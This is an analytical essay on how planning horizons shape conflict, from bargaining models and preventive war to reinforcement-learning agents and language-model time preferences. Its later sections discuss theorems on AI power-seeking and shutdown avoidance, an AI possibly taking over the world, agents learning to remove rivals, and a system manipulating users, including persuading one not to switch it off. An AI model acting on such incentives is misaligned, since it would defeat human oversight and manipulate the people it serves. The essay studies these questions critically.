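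A and B could agree on a division and avoid the ten-period war if B became as patient as A, with γ = 0.99, or if A became as impatient as B. A longer horizon can therefore lead to peace or war in the same dispute, depending on which side's horizon lengthens.

Spaniel and colleagues illustrate the model with the Sri Lankan civil war, in which the Tamil Tigers eventually lost but for more than two decades held territory with its own courts and bank. They also mention Vietnam, where the United States could preserve South Vietnam by fighting, while its enemies were prepared to wait much longer. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because Spaniel and colleagues did not measure either side's patience independently.

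According to Spaniel and colleagues, David Edelstein argues that preventive war is most tempting when the declining state is patient and the rising state is impatient. Fearon's model helps explain why. With Tingley's numbers, a declining state with γ = 0.49 would accept peace in return for 98 per cent of the first period's income. A patient rising state would pay this to protect its later gains. One that cared only about the present would refuse, because it would keep 0.02 units if it paid but could expect 0.1 units from a war.

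## Attacks made out of fear of unknown intentions

Two parties that both prefer peace may still fight if neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Suppose the agent doesn't want to harm its neighbour but suspects that the neighbour might attack. The neighbour doesn't want a fight either, but it knows that a frightened agent might strike first, which gives it a reason to strike before the agent does. The agent can work this out too, so it has more to fear. Writers on conflict call this a *Hobbesian trap*, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

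In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear could feed on itself between two players who reason correctly and understand their predicament. If it can, a small initial probability of attack will grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side comes to fear that the other will attack out of fear.

### How a small doubt can spread

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modelled the trap as a game in which neither side knows how much an attack would cost the other. Suppose a party that keeps the peace loses 10 if its rival attacks, while a party that attacks a peaceful rival gains 2. Attacking also has a cost, which can be material or moral. A party whose cost is 4 faces these payoffs:

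| | Rival keeps the peace | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | 0 | −10 |
| Attack | −2 | −4 |

This party would leave a peaceful rival alone, but it does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 25 per cent. More generally, a party with cost c attacks when

c < 2 + 8q,

where q is the chance that its rival will attack.

Only a party whose cost of attacking is below 2 would attack a rival it knew to be peaceful. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 1.9 and 6.9, so that 2 per cent of parties are below 2, and each party knows its own cost but not its rival's. A 2 per cent chance of being attacked is enough to make parties with costs between 2 and 2.16 attack as well. That raises the chance of attack to 5 per cent, which leads still more parties to attack.

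| Step in the reasoning | Parties attack if their cost is below | Share of parties that attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.42 | 10% |
| 4 | 2.83 | 19% |
| 5 | 3.48 | 32% |
| 6 | 4.53 | 53% |
| 7 | 6.21 | 86% |
| 8 | 8.89 | 100% |

All the parties attack, although 98 per cent of them would have kept the peace with a rival they trusted.

Fear multiplies attacks this much here because many parties have costs only slightly above the level at which they would attack anyway. If costs were instead distributed evenly from 1.9 to 14.9, slightly under 1 per cent of parties would attack a peaceful rival, and fear would raise the share attacking to only 2 per cent.

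### Why a longer horizon brings more suspects

The 10 units that a victim loses represent the value of its future, which is higher for a more patient party. If the loss were 100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the party with a cost of 4 would attack once it saw a 2 per cent chance of being attacked. If the loss were 1,000, a 0.2 per cent chance would be enough. But patience has this effect only if it raises the loss by a larger proportion than the cost of attacking. If every payoff grew tenfold, the party would still need a 25 per cent chance.

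An agent that looks further ahead also has more rivals to suspect. Suppose a weaker rival's strength grows 2 per cent per period faster than the agent's. The table shows how long the rival would take to catch up and how much weight the agent gives today to a loss at that date.

| Rival's strength compared with the agent's | Periods until it catches up | Weight of a loss then, γ = 0.99 | Weight of a loss then, γ = 0.999 |
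|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 35 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| One hundredth | 233 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| One millionth | 698 | 0.0009 | 0.50 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 can practically ignore a rival that has a millionth of its strength and needs 698 periods to catch up. An agent with γ = 0.999 gives about half weight to what that rival might do once it catches up. It also has little idea what the rival will want by then, because governments and values can change many times over that period. Good evidence that the rival is peaceful today therefore reassures a far-sighted agent less than a short-sighted one.

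A long relationship gives each side time to learn about the other. In a 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and a co-author distinguish mistrust (uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities) from misperception (imperfect observation of its actions). The published version, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), finds that the outcome of repeated dealings depends on who sees the misleading evidence. Public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to "conflict traps". If the parties have limited memories, conflict can recur in cycles.

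### Simulated civilisations that grow, hide and attack

Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis argued in 2018 that civilisations on different planets might attack out of fear, because they might be unable to translate each other's messages but could easily build weapons to destroy each other. In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, Kuusela and Roy (2024) tested this idea by simulating two civilisations.

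Each civilisation has a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A higher level lets it observe and attack over a greater distance, though its observations contain errors. At each step, the program picks one civilisation at random to act. That civilisation can attack, do nothing, or hide by making its technology look less advanced. An attack succeeds if the target is weaker and within range, and it sends the target back to the beginning of its development.

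Being destroyed has a reward of −1. The reward for attacking ranges from −0.2 to 0.1 across runs, and Kuusela and Roy interpret it mainly as a measure of morality. They call civilisations with an attack reward of 0 "selfish" and those with an attack reward of −0.1 "weakly universalist". The civilisations discount later rewards by a constant factor and ignore those whose weight falls below a fixed minimum.

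The civilisations also differ in their level of reasoning. A level 1 civilisation assumes that its rival acts at random, while a level 2 civilisation treats its rival as a level 1 planner with its own beliefs and aims.

When attacking had a positive reward, the stronger civilisation attacked on nearly all its turns, so about half of all actions were attacks. When the reward was zero, the stronger civilisation attacked on about half its turns, so about a quarter of all actions were attacks. When the reward was negative, attacks were rare.

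Fear does not explain those last attacks well. Kuusela and Roy found that frequent attacks kept the weaker civilisation so weak that the stronger one "cannot plan far enough into future" to see the benefit of striking early. With no visible benefit, a free attack was worth as much to the stronger civilisation as doing nothing, so it had no reason to prefer either.

In another experiment, the stronger civilisation thought that the weaker one might soon overtake it. If both were selfish, the stronger one now attacked in every run. The comparison suggests that a civilisation attacks more consistently when the threat lies within its planning horizon, although Kuusela and Roy changed the starting situation here and not the discount factor.

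Weakly universalist civilisations would rather not attack, so they can be used to test whether fear leads to attacks. At level 1, the stronger civilisation was more likely to attack the surer it was that its rival would overtake it. It expected its rival to act at random, and such a rival might attack at any time, which makes it dangerous once it is stronger. At level 2, the stronger civilisation never attacked, because it understood that its rival would also rather not attack and would have nothing to fear from a civilisation it had overtaken.

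Kuusela and Roy then made each civilisation believe there was an even chance that the other was selfish, though both were still weakly universalist. The table shows what level 2 civilisations did in the overtaking scenario. Each range covers different beliefs about how likely the overtaking was and what the rival thought about it.

| Civilisations | Stronger one attacks | Weaker one hides |
|---|---|---|
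| Both selfish, and each knows it | 100% | 17–66% |
| Both weakly universalist, and each knows it | 0% | 0–8% |
| Both weakly universalist, but each gives even odds that the other is selfish | 0–23% | 31–50% |

Nearly all the attacks in the last row came when the stronger civilisation was most confident that its rival would overtake it. In those cases it attacked in 14 to 23 per cent of runs, and it never attacked when it thought being overtaken was unlikely. The margins of error are almost 25 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly one half. Still, attacks occurred at all four settings with the highest chance of overtaking, and at none of the 16 settings where each side knew the other's intentions. Doubt about intentions probably caused some attacks, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

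Reasoning about the rival's aims stopped the attacks when those aims were known to be peaceful, but some attacks returned when the aims were uncertain. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, which describes higher-order reasoning as reinforcing the trap.

A longer horizon would probably make such attacks more common. Suppose a rival is certain to overtake the agent after D periods, has an even chance of being selfish, and will destroy the agent at once if it is. If an attack costs 0.1 and removes the rival for good, it is worthwhile when

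0.5γᴰ > 0.1.

With γ = 0.9, the agent attacks only if the rival will overtake it within 15 periods. With γ = 0.99, it attacks if the rival will overtake it within 160.

Kuusela and Roy suggest that their results may help explain why ceasefires break down, and they call for an international approach through alliances such as the United Nations. The simulation gives little support for that remedy, because its two civilisations cannot talk to each other and have no third party to turn to.

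### Why a first strike may not bring safety

The simulated attacks also arrive instantly and always destroy a weaker target within range. Kuusela and Roy chose these assumptions knowing an earlier paper had argued that real attacks would be much less reliable. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) compares an interstellar first strike with the preventive nuclear war that some American planners proposed in the early Cold War.

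Advocates of preventive war argued that war would come sooner or later, and that a later war would be worse because the weapons would be more destructive. In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed to President Eisenhower that the United States deliberately bring on a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to menace it. Korhonen calls the logic mathematically sound, but it holds only if the yearly chance of war does not fall too quickly. If the chance were 1 per cent in the first year and halved every year after that, the total chance over all time would be only about 2 per cent.

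Korhonen thinks fear of retaliation was a major reason nobody launched such a war, and that the same fear would restrain civilisations in space. Destroying another civilisation brings security only if that civilisation could be a threat, in which case it may also be able to hit back.

This leaves out a rival that is harmless today but dangerous later, which is the kind that worries a far-sighted agent. Distance gives such a rival some protection that neighbours on the same planet lack. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spaced civilisations, they would be about 200 light years apart. A signal would take 200 years to reach the attacker, and a weapon moving at almost the speed of light would take another 200 years to arrive. The target would have had at least 400 years to develop since it sent the signal, and could be the stronger side by then.

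The attacker could also misjudge the target from the start. Korhonen imagines a sixteenth-century invader who sees pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes from their sails that his war galleon is safe. An advanced civilisation might even imitate a weak one to draw out aggressive neighbours and destroy them.

To escape punishment, the attacker must find every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid alarming any other civilisation that could attack it in turn. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that it will be attacked is

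1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5 per cent.

At 90 per cent each, the chance is 34 per cent. Korhonen notes that experts think the ability to destroy ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold only about 8 per cent of the country's people, so an 18.5 per cent chance of losing everything should make an attacker hesitate.

The risk of a counterattack may not deter a very patient agent, because leaving the rival alone is also risky. Suppose a counterattack would be fatal, and the attacker has an 81.5 per cent chance of escaping one and then being permanently safe. By the rule for attacks that can fail, an agent with γ = 0.99 attacks only if the rival's hazard is above about one in 435 per period, while the threshold for an agent with γ = 0.9999 is about one in 44,000.

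Survivors and witnesses give a patient agent a better reason for restraint, since the danger they pose can last. Korhonen estimates that 5,000 survivors could repopulate the Earth to seven billion in a little over 700 years at 1 per cent growth a year. At that rate it would take about 1,400 years, and doing it in 700 would require 2 per cent. Either period would seem almost permanent to an agent with a century-long horizon, but very short to one with a horizon of a million years.

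Witnesses would learn that the attacker is willing to destroy others without provocation. Korhonen thinks the most likely witnesses are colonies founded by the victim's species or the attacker's own. If their hostility raises the attacker's total hazard from one in a million to two in a million per period, an agent with γ = 0.99 loses about a hundredth of a period's reward, while one with γ = 0.9999 loses about 97 periods' worth. A more patient agent therefore gives more weight to an attack's effect on long-run danger, which makes attacks that remove enemies more attractive to it and attacks that create them less attractive.

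Korhonen doesn't claim that every civilisation would be deterred, and excludes attacks made from ideology or by accident. Korhonen also treats the ability to travel between stars as a danger in itself. A one-tonne probe moving at half the speed of light carries about 3.3 gigatons of energy, roughly half the estimated yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. A civilisation confined to one planet might fear such a probe whatever its builders intended.

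### What talking and repeated dealings did in the laboratory

People, unlike the simulated civilisations, can talk to their rivals. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the effect of talking in a two-stage bargaining game where players know that power will shift. In each stage, a rising player offers a declining player a share of one unit, and the declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a fight takes the units from both stages, and each side pays a cost C. If the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is P, theory predicts war when 2P − C is greater than one, because fighting is then worth more to the declining player than the whole first unit.

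Only the declining player can start a war, so the results show how people respond to a commitment problem, not to a rival who might strike first.

Wars were less common when the shift of power was smaller and when the rising player could commit to its second offer, though the differences were far smaller than theory predicts. Exchanging free-form messages before each game also reduced the number of wars, even though the messages were not binding. High fighting costs almost eliminated war when the rising player made the largest first offer it could.

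Playing repeatedly with the same partner also reduced war. In Tingley's experiment, a longer future increased war, but there a war settled the division for good, whereas these partners played each other again after a war.

### Preventive attacks on parties that have not armed

Governments often know that a rival could arm but not whether it is doing so. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts of power come from military investments that states choose to make, not from economic growth that nobody controls. If a rival's investments are perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive war deters them and peace prevails. If they can stay hidden, the rival may be tempted to arm and present the result as a *fait accompli*. Its adversary knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival has armed.

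In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, David Lake says the model's key innovation is the delay between investment and military strength. This delay leaves time for a preventive war after a programme has started but before it has produced weapons.

The level of suspicion needed to justify such a war depends on the agent's planning horizon. Suppose a secret programme, if it exists, will lower the agent's payoff by 0.2 units in every later period, and a war that is certain to end it will lower the payoff by 2 units once.

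| Discount factor γ | Discounted loss if the rival is arming | Suspicion needed to justify war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.8 | No suspicion is enough |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 199.8 | 1% |

The most patient agent in the table will attack if it thinks there is just over a 1 per cent chance that a rival is arming. If its estimates are accurate, about 99 in every 100 wars it starts at that level of suspicion will be against rivals that were not arming. Each attack is still rational given what the agent knew, so finding no weapons afterwards does not prove that the attacker miscalculated or lied, but it does not show that the suspicion was reasonable either.

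States can also be unsure how soon a rival will acquire a new weapon. In Bas and Coe (2012), *Arms Diffusion and War*, a new military technology reaches each side at an unpredictable time. A state therefore decides whether to attack based on the shift in power it expects. It may attack to prevent a shift that would never have happened, or it may wait too long. Bas and Coe argue that the United States did not fight to keep its nuclear monopoly partly because it expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did.

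In Bas and Coe's model, fear of a future war can also cause a war now. In Fearon's model, the declining state fears only a bad peace, because power always shifts in the same direction. Bas and Coe let either side gain the advantage later, so each may expect its rival to start a preventive war at some point. The more likely this future war seems, the less a state gains by keeping the peace until then.

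Uncertainty can also discourage states from attacking. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines states that must estimate future shifts of power from past and present capabilities, and finds that models in which states foresee these shifts predict too much war. States may therefore be more inclined to wait when they are unsure how strong a rival will become, but more inclined to attack when they are unsure whether it is already arming.

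Inspections can be worth almost as much to an agent as avoiding war altogether. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.999 thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is arming. Without inspections, it attacks and loses 2 units by doing so. If inspectors could establish the truth before any weapons were ready, it would attack only if the rival were arming, and its expected loss would fall to 0.1 units. It should therefore be willing to give up as much as 1.9 units for the inspection.

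Reliable inspections also affect whether the rival arms. An agent with γ = 0.99 or 0.999 would fight to stop an arms programme it could see, so its rival has no reason to start one. An agent with γ = 0.9 would not fight, because it would lose 2 units in the war and avoid a loss of only 1.8, so its rival can arm openly. Patience therefore helps an agent deter a rival whose actions it can see, but makes it more likely to attack an innocent rival when it can't see what that rival is doing.

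## What reinforcement-learning agents with longer horizons do

Each calculation so far was for a particular agent with a particular reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers have also tried to prove what most agents would do regardless of their rewards, and have trained simulated agents to see how they treat rivals.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It models the world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes expected discounted reward.

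To measure an agent's power in state s, they calculate the most it could earn from there under each of many reward functions and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the most the agent can earn from s under a given reward function. Subtracting R(s), the reward for s itself, leaves only what the agent earns afterward. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches one.

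Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states chooses the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

### Why patience counts against shutdown

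Both of these values are the same at every γ, but the discount factor affects how often shutdown is the best choice. In a simplified version of Turner and colleagues' example, the agent can either shut down or go through a doorway into a room with n states, where it can settle in whichever state it likes best. The doorway gives a reward of e for one step, and the best state in the room gives m in every later step. If the shutdown state gives s in every step, shutting down is better when

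s > (1 − γ)e + γm.

With random rewards as before, the probability of this is 1/2 − γ(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

| Discount factor γ | Shutdown is best, room of 2 states | Shutdown is best, room of 99 states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 6% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 1% |

An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next step, and the doorway is as likely as the shutdown state to have the higher reward. A patient agent will accept a low-reward doorway to reach a high-reward state, and a large room is likely to contain one. With a small room, though, a third of reward functions favour shutdown even at γ = 1, so the share that favours avoiding it is far below the "almost all" in Saklakov's model of an AI system facing shutdown.

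Turner and colleagues draw the same contrast between the two extremes. With γ = 0 and random rewards, an agent choosing between two rooms is equally likely to prefer either. With γ = 1, the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only the states where it ends up matter. This lets the researchers prove results for many more environments, including the video game Pac-Man. A player caught by a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, whereas a surviving player can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's score.

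Their shutdown result is for γ = 1. They also prove that, at every γ, an agent tends to prefer one set of options to another if the first contains a matching copy of the second. But a room behind a doorway doesn't contain a copy of shutdown, because shutting down brings the agent to its final state one step sooner.

Whether an agent discounts future rewards or considers only its long-run average reward can change which choice is optimal more often. Turner and colleagues' full example has eight states: the starting point, the shutdown state, and three states in each of two rooms. Suppose six states give a reward of 1 and two give nothing, which allows 28 arrangements. At any γ between 0 and 1, there are seven arrangements where shutting down is optimal and entering the more flexible room is not, and six where the opposite is true. With long-run average reward, only one arrangement favours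 shutdown in this way, and seven favour the more flexible room. But when γ is close to 1, six of the seven arrangements that favour shutdown do so only because of one step's reward at the doorway.

The theorems cover optimal policies in fully observable worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is near one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. But they write that they "do not yet formally understand" if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others.

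*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results from optimal policies to many ways of making decisions. It predicts that most possible objectives would give a highly intelligent AI system an incentive to take over the world. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that even the extended results describe tendencies across many objectives and not what any particular agent will do.

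### Does a useful goal become a dangerous one?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about such things that they would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems show only that many goals favour keeping options open. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with.

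Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. With random rewards and γ = 1, the agent prefers a room of 99 states to a single shutdown state 99 times in 100, but prefers a Dreamland of 900 states to that room about nine times in ten.

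If agents would choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, counting states is also a poor way to predict how they regard shutdown.

This objection undermines the percentages in the table above, which depend on how finely the model divides up the world. It matters less for the concern about agents with particular goals. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, and it cannot make paperclips after shutdown. But this argument depends on what the agent wants, and the theorems are designed to avoid assumptions about that.

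Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that shuffling an agent's rewards reveals little about what the agent will do. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut down, even though most ways of reassigning those values would make it avoid shutdown. The number of such reassignments matters only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad also says that the theorems favour both rooms over shutdown at every discount factor, but the example with two unrewarded states contradicts this.

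Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney replaces the stream of discounted rewards with decision trees, in which the agent makes a series of choices and cares only about the final outcome. If one choice keeps open every outcome that another offers, and some further ones, it is at least as good whatever the agent's goal. But often each choice leads to some outcomes that the other doesn't, and then judging which gives more power requires knowing something about the goal.

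Tarsney concludes that power is useful for most goals, but that knowing this may not help much in predicting behaviour. It helps more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would let it bring about almost any outcome. These decision trees contain no discount factor, so the defence does not directly address patience. Tarsney is also unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to give AI systems the right goals.

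Thorstad is more optimistic on that point. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it said it would not and gave moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as evidence that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing are less likely to misread their goals than simple game-playing agents. Turner had already argued in a thesis that an AI system may know what people want and still not do it. GPT-4o's reply shows that it could recognise the plan as wrong, but a reply to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act while pursuing a goal.

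In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad points out that the argument also needs an account of how agents balance conflicting goals. For a system that values both its work and its users' wishes, the outcome depends on the weight it gives to each. More patience increases the value of the work it would lose by shutting down.

### Simulated players that learned to remove a rival

An early experiment tested what agents learn when removing a rival brings no direct reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on a game called Gathering, in which two players move around a grid collecting apples. Each apple is worth one point and grows back after a fixed delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set number of steps. Neither player gains or loses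 points from the removal, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the discounted future reward from each possible action. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate but sometimes acted at random to explore. The default discount factor was 0.99, and each game lasted 1,000 steps. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarce and when a hit removed the rival for longer.

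Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents' discount factor. Agents with a higher discount factor learned to attack more readily, except when apples were very plentiful. The apples then grew back faster than one player could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by removing its rival. Leibo and colleagues show the size of the effect only in graphs, without giving numbers.

They think patience matters in Gathering because an attack pays off only later. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose two players normally share the apples equally. An attacker spends ten steps aiming, during which it collects nothing, and then gets both shares for N steps. The attack is worthwhile when

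γ¹⁰(1 − γᴺ) > 1 − γ¹⁰.

If the rival is gone for 25 steps, the attacker gains when γ is above about 0.945. If the rival is gone for 100 steps, that threshold is about 0.933. If the rival is gone for only ten steps, the attack is never worthwhile, because the attacker's losses equal its gains and come sooner.

A higher discount factor also reduced cooperation in Wolfpack, a game where two wolves chase prey. When one wolf catches the prey, every wolf close enough receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Wolves with a higher discount factor made more captures alone. This result is harder to explain than the one in Gathering, because waiting for a partner also means accepting a delay for a larger reward. Leibo and colleagues suggest a reason only for the Gathering result. A higher discount factor also makes a network's estimates depend on more distant events, which may make cooperation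 harder to learn. The experiment cannot separate this effect on learning from the effect of valuing the future more.

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival takes skill, but more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together takes skill. Agents trained on a larger store of past experience attacked less in Gathering, because the extra practice improved their dodging more than their aim. An agent may therefore stay peaceful because it has never learned to attack well, even if attacking would earn it more reward.

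The Gathering results support the idea that patient agents have more reason to remove a competitor when the benefits come later. They are less informative about remote threats, because the players were competing for apples that both wanted now, a removed player always came back, and no attack could end a player's rewards for good. Players still had some reason to fire out of fear, since one that never fired could lose its turn at the apples to one that did. But the agents treated each other as part of the environment and did not reason about what a rival might want or become.

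### Changing people's minds instead of removing them

An agent that faces a threat from people may find it easier to change what they want than to use force. For example, a system that expects its user to switch it off could persuade the user to keep it running. Carroll and colleagues' analysis concerns influence in general, not threats, but it shows how this strategy depends on the agent's planning horizon.

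*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose users' preferences can change. It defines a system as influencing a user if the user's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes such influence less likely. The paper explains the disagreement by showing that the horizon has three separate effects.

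A longer horizon lets the system find more ways to influence people. If a form of manipulation takes at least 50 steps, a system that optimises over only 20 cannot carry it out in training.

A longer horizon also gives an agent more time to make up for reward it loses at first by influencing someone. In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. He dislikes them at first, so the first one gives a reward of −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gives a reward of 100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps, its best policy is to convert him, even though he would have objected beforehand.

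Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a world where nothing is random, the user can have either of two sets of preferences, and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always bring the change about. The reasoning is the same as for removing a threat. If changing the user's preferences first reduces reward by 20 units and then adds half a unit per step, it increases total reward only for a system that counts more than 40 later steps.

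The remaining effect works in the other direction, because an agent with a longer horizon can account for costs that an agent with a short one ignores. Clickbait increases a user's engagement at first but later reduces their trust in the recommendations. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

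The same three effects would apply to a plan for removing a threat. An agent with a longer horizon can find slower and subtler plans and has longer to benefit from them, but it also takes into account more of the distrust that would follow if people found out.

### Long plans built on inaccurate models

Whether the agent plans to persuade, wait or attack, it has to predict what will happen from limited experience. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent with an inaccurate model can do better by planning over a shorter horizon than the one it cares about.

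The discount factor used to measure an agent's performance can differ from the one the agent uses to plan. If the agent's model of the world were perfect, the only benefit of planning with a lower factor would be to save computing time. But when the agent estimates its model from a small amount of data, a high planning factor can lead it to choose a policy that exploits errors in the model. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, as when someone draws an elaborate curve through a few data points.

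The planning discount factor controls how many policies the agent might choose. With γ = 0, there is normally only one candidate, the policy that takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some model of the world. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and Jiang and colleagues' theorem implies that at least 256 of them could be optimal when γ is high enough. With more candidates, it is more likely that one looks good only because the model is wrong.

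They also prove a limit on how much the agent can lose. Let H* be the effective horizon that it cares about and H the shorter one that it uses for planning. With high probability, the loss, counted in units of the largest possible reward, is at most

(H* − H) + 2H²ε,

where ε measures the uncertainty in the model and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. The term in brackets is the possible loss from looking less far ahead. The other term is the possible loss from trusting the model, and it grows with the square of the planning horizon. If ε is treated as fixed, the limit is lowest when H is 1/(4ε), so an agent needs about a hundred times as much data to justify planning ten times as far ahead. The formula is pessimistic, and real losses are usually much smaller, but it shows why more data justifies a longer horizon.

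Experiments agreed with the theory. Jiang and colleagues created 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions and evaluated every policy with γ = 0.99. When agents had little data, planning with a lower discount factor often gave better results, and the best discount factor for planning rose as they gathered more data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) varies the horizon from state to state, so the agent plans less far ahead where its model's errors accumulate more. Its agents learned more efficiently than those trained with the standard methods tested.

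This problem is especially likely with remote threats, because an agent has seldom seen one carried out. Suppose the agent estimates the danger from its neighbour by watching other agents live beside similar neighbours for a total of 1,000 periods. If the true hazard is one in a million per period, it will see no attack 999 times in 1,000 and conclude that there is no danger. Otherwise it will almost certainly see exactly one attack and estimate the hazard at one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. An agent planning with γ = 0.999 would then give up as much as 500 periods of reward to remove a threat that reduces its expected reward by only one period's worth. An agent planning with γ = 0.9 that made the same mistake would give up less than a tenth of a period's reward.

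The shorter planning horizon limits what the agent will do in response to the estimate, but it does not correct the estimate. It would also lead the agent to ignore a distant danger that was real and well established. Jiang and colleagues' result therefore gives an agent reason to wait for better evidence before acting on long-range fears, and that reason weakens as evidence accumulates.

### How far ahead language models look

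Each agent in Leibo and colleagues' experiment chose its actions using estimates that included the discount factor, so changing that factor directly changed how far ahead the agent looked. A language model that plans in words does not choose between plans by comparing such estimates. Developers can discount rewards during training, but they cannot assume that the model's learned goals will discount the future at the same rate. Those goals may extend well beyond its training tasks, as with the system described earlier whose goal is to have gold coins for all time.

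Thorstad's 2024 paper distinguishes the function that training rewards from any function a system learns to pursue. Turner's thesis describes hypothetical agents that developers reward for completing tasks but that learn to value staying alive and gaining resources, because these helped them complete tasks. According to *The Veto Variable*, Turner has also argued that trained systems do not generally aim for reward at all. If so, theorems about the best policy for a reward function do not directly describe trained systems, though they could still apply to whatever goals those systems have learned. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether the most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as having negative value.

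The training discount factor doesn't settle how patient a language model is, so researchers have tried to measure patience by asking models to choose between rewards. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes the usual choice as between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how quickly a reward loses value as the delay grows.

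*LLM economicus?* (2024) tested models with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years. Every model discounted delayed money more steeply than people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely matched the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential curve, which has a constant discount factor, matched them poorly. Across the models it tested, the hyperbolic curve fitted larger models better. Its main analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve.

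*Utility Engineering* infers that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the discount curve is not enough to show this. A hyperbolic discounter that halves the value of a reward after one month gives a reward a year away about 8 per cent of its full weight, while an exponential discounter that takes off 5 per cent a month gives it 54 per cent. The hyperbolic discounter gives more weight only at much longer delays, such as ten years, when it gives 0.8 per cent and the exponential discounter gives 0.2 per cent. A model can therefore discount hyperbolically and still be very impatient, so the results of the two papers don't conflict.

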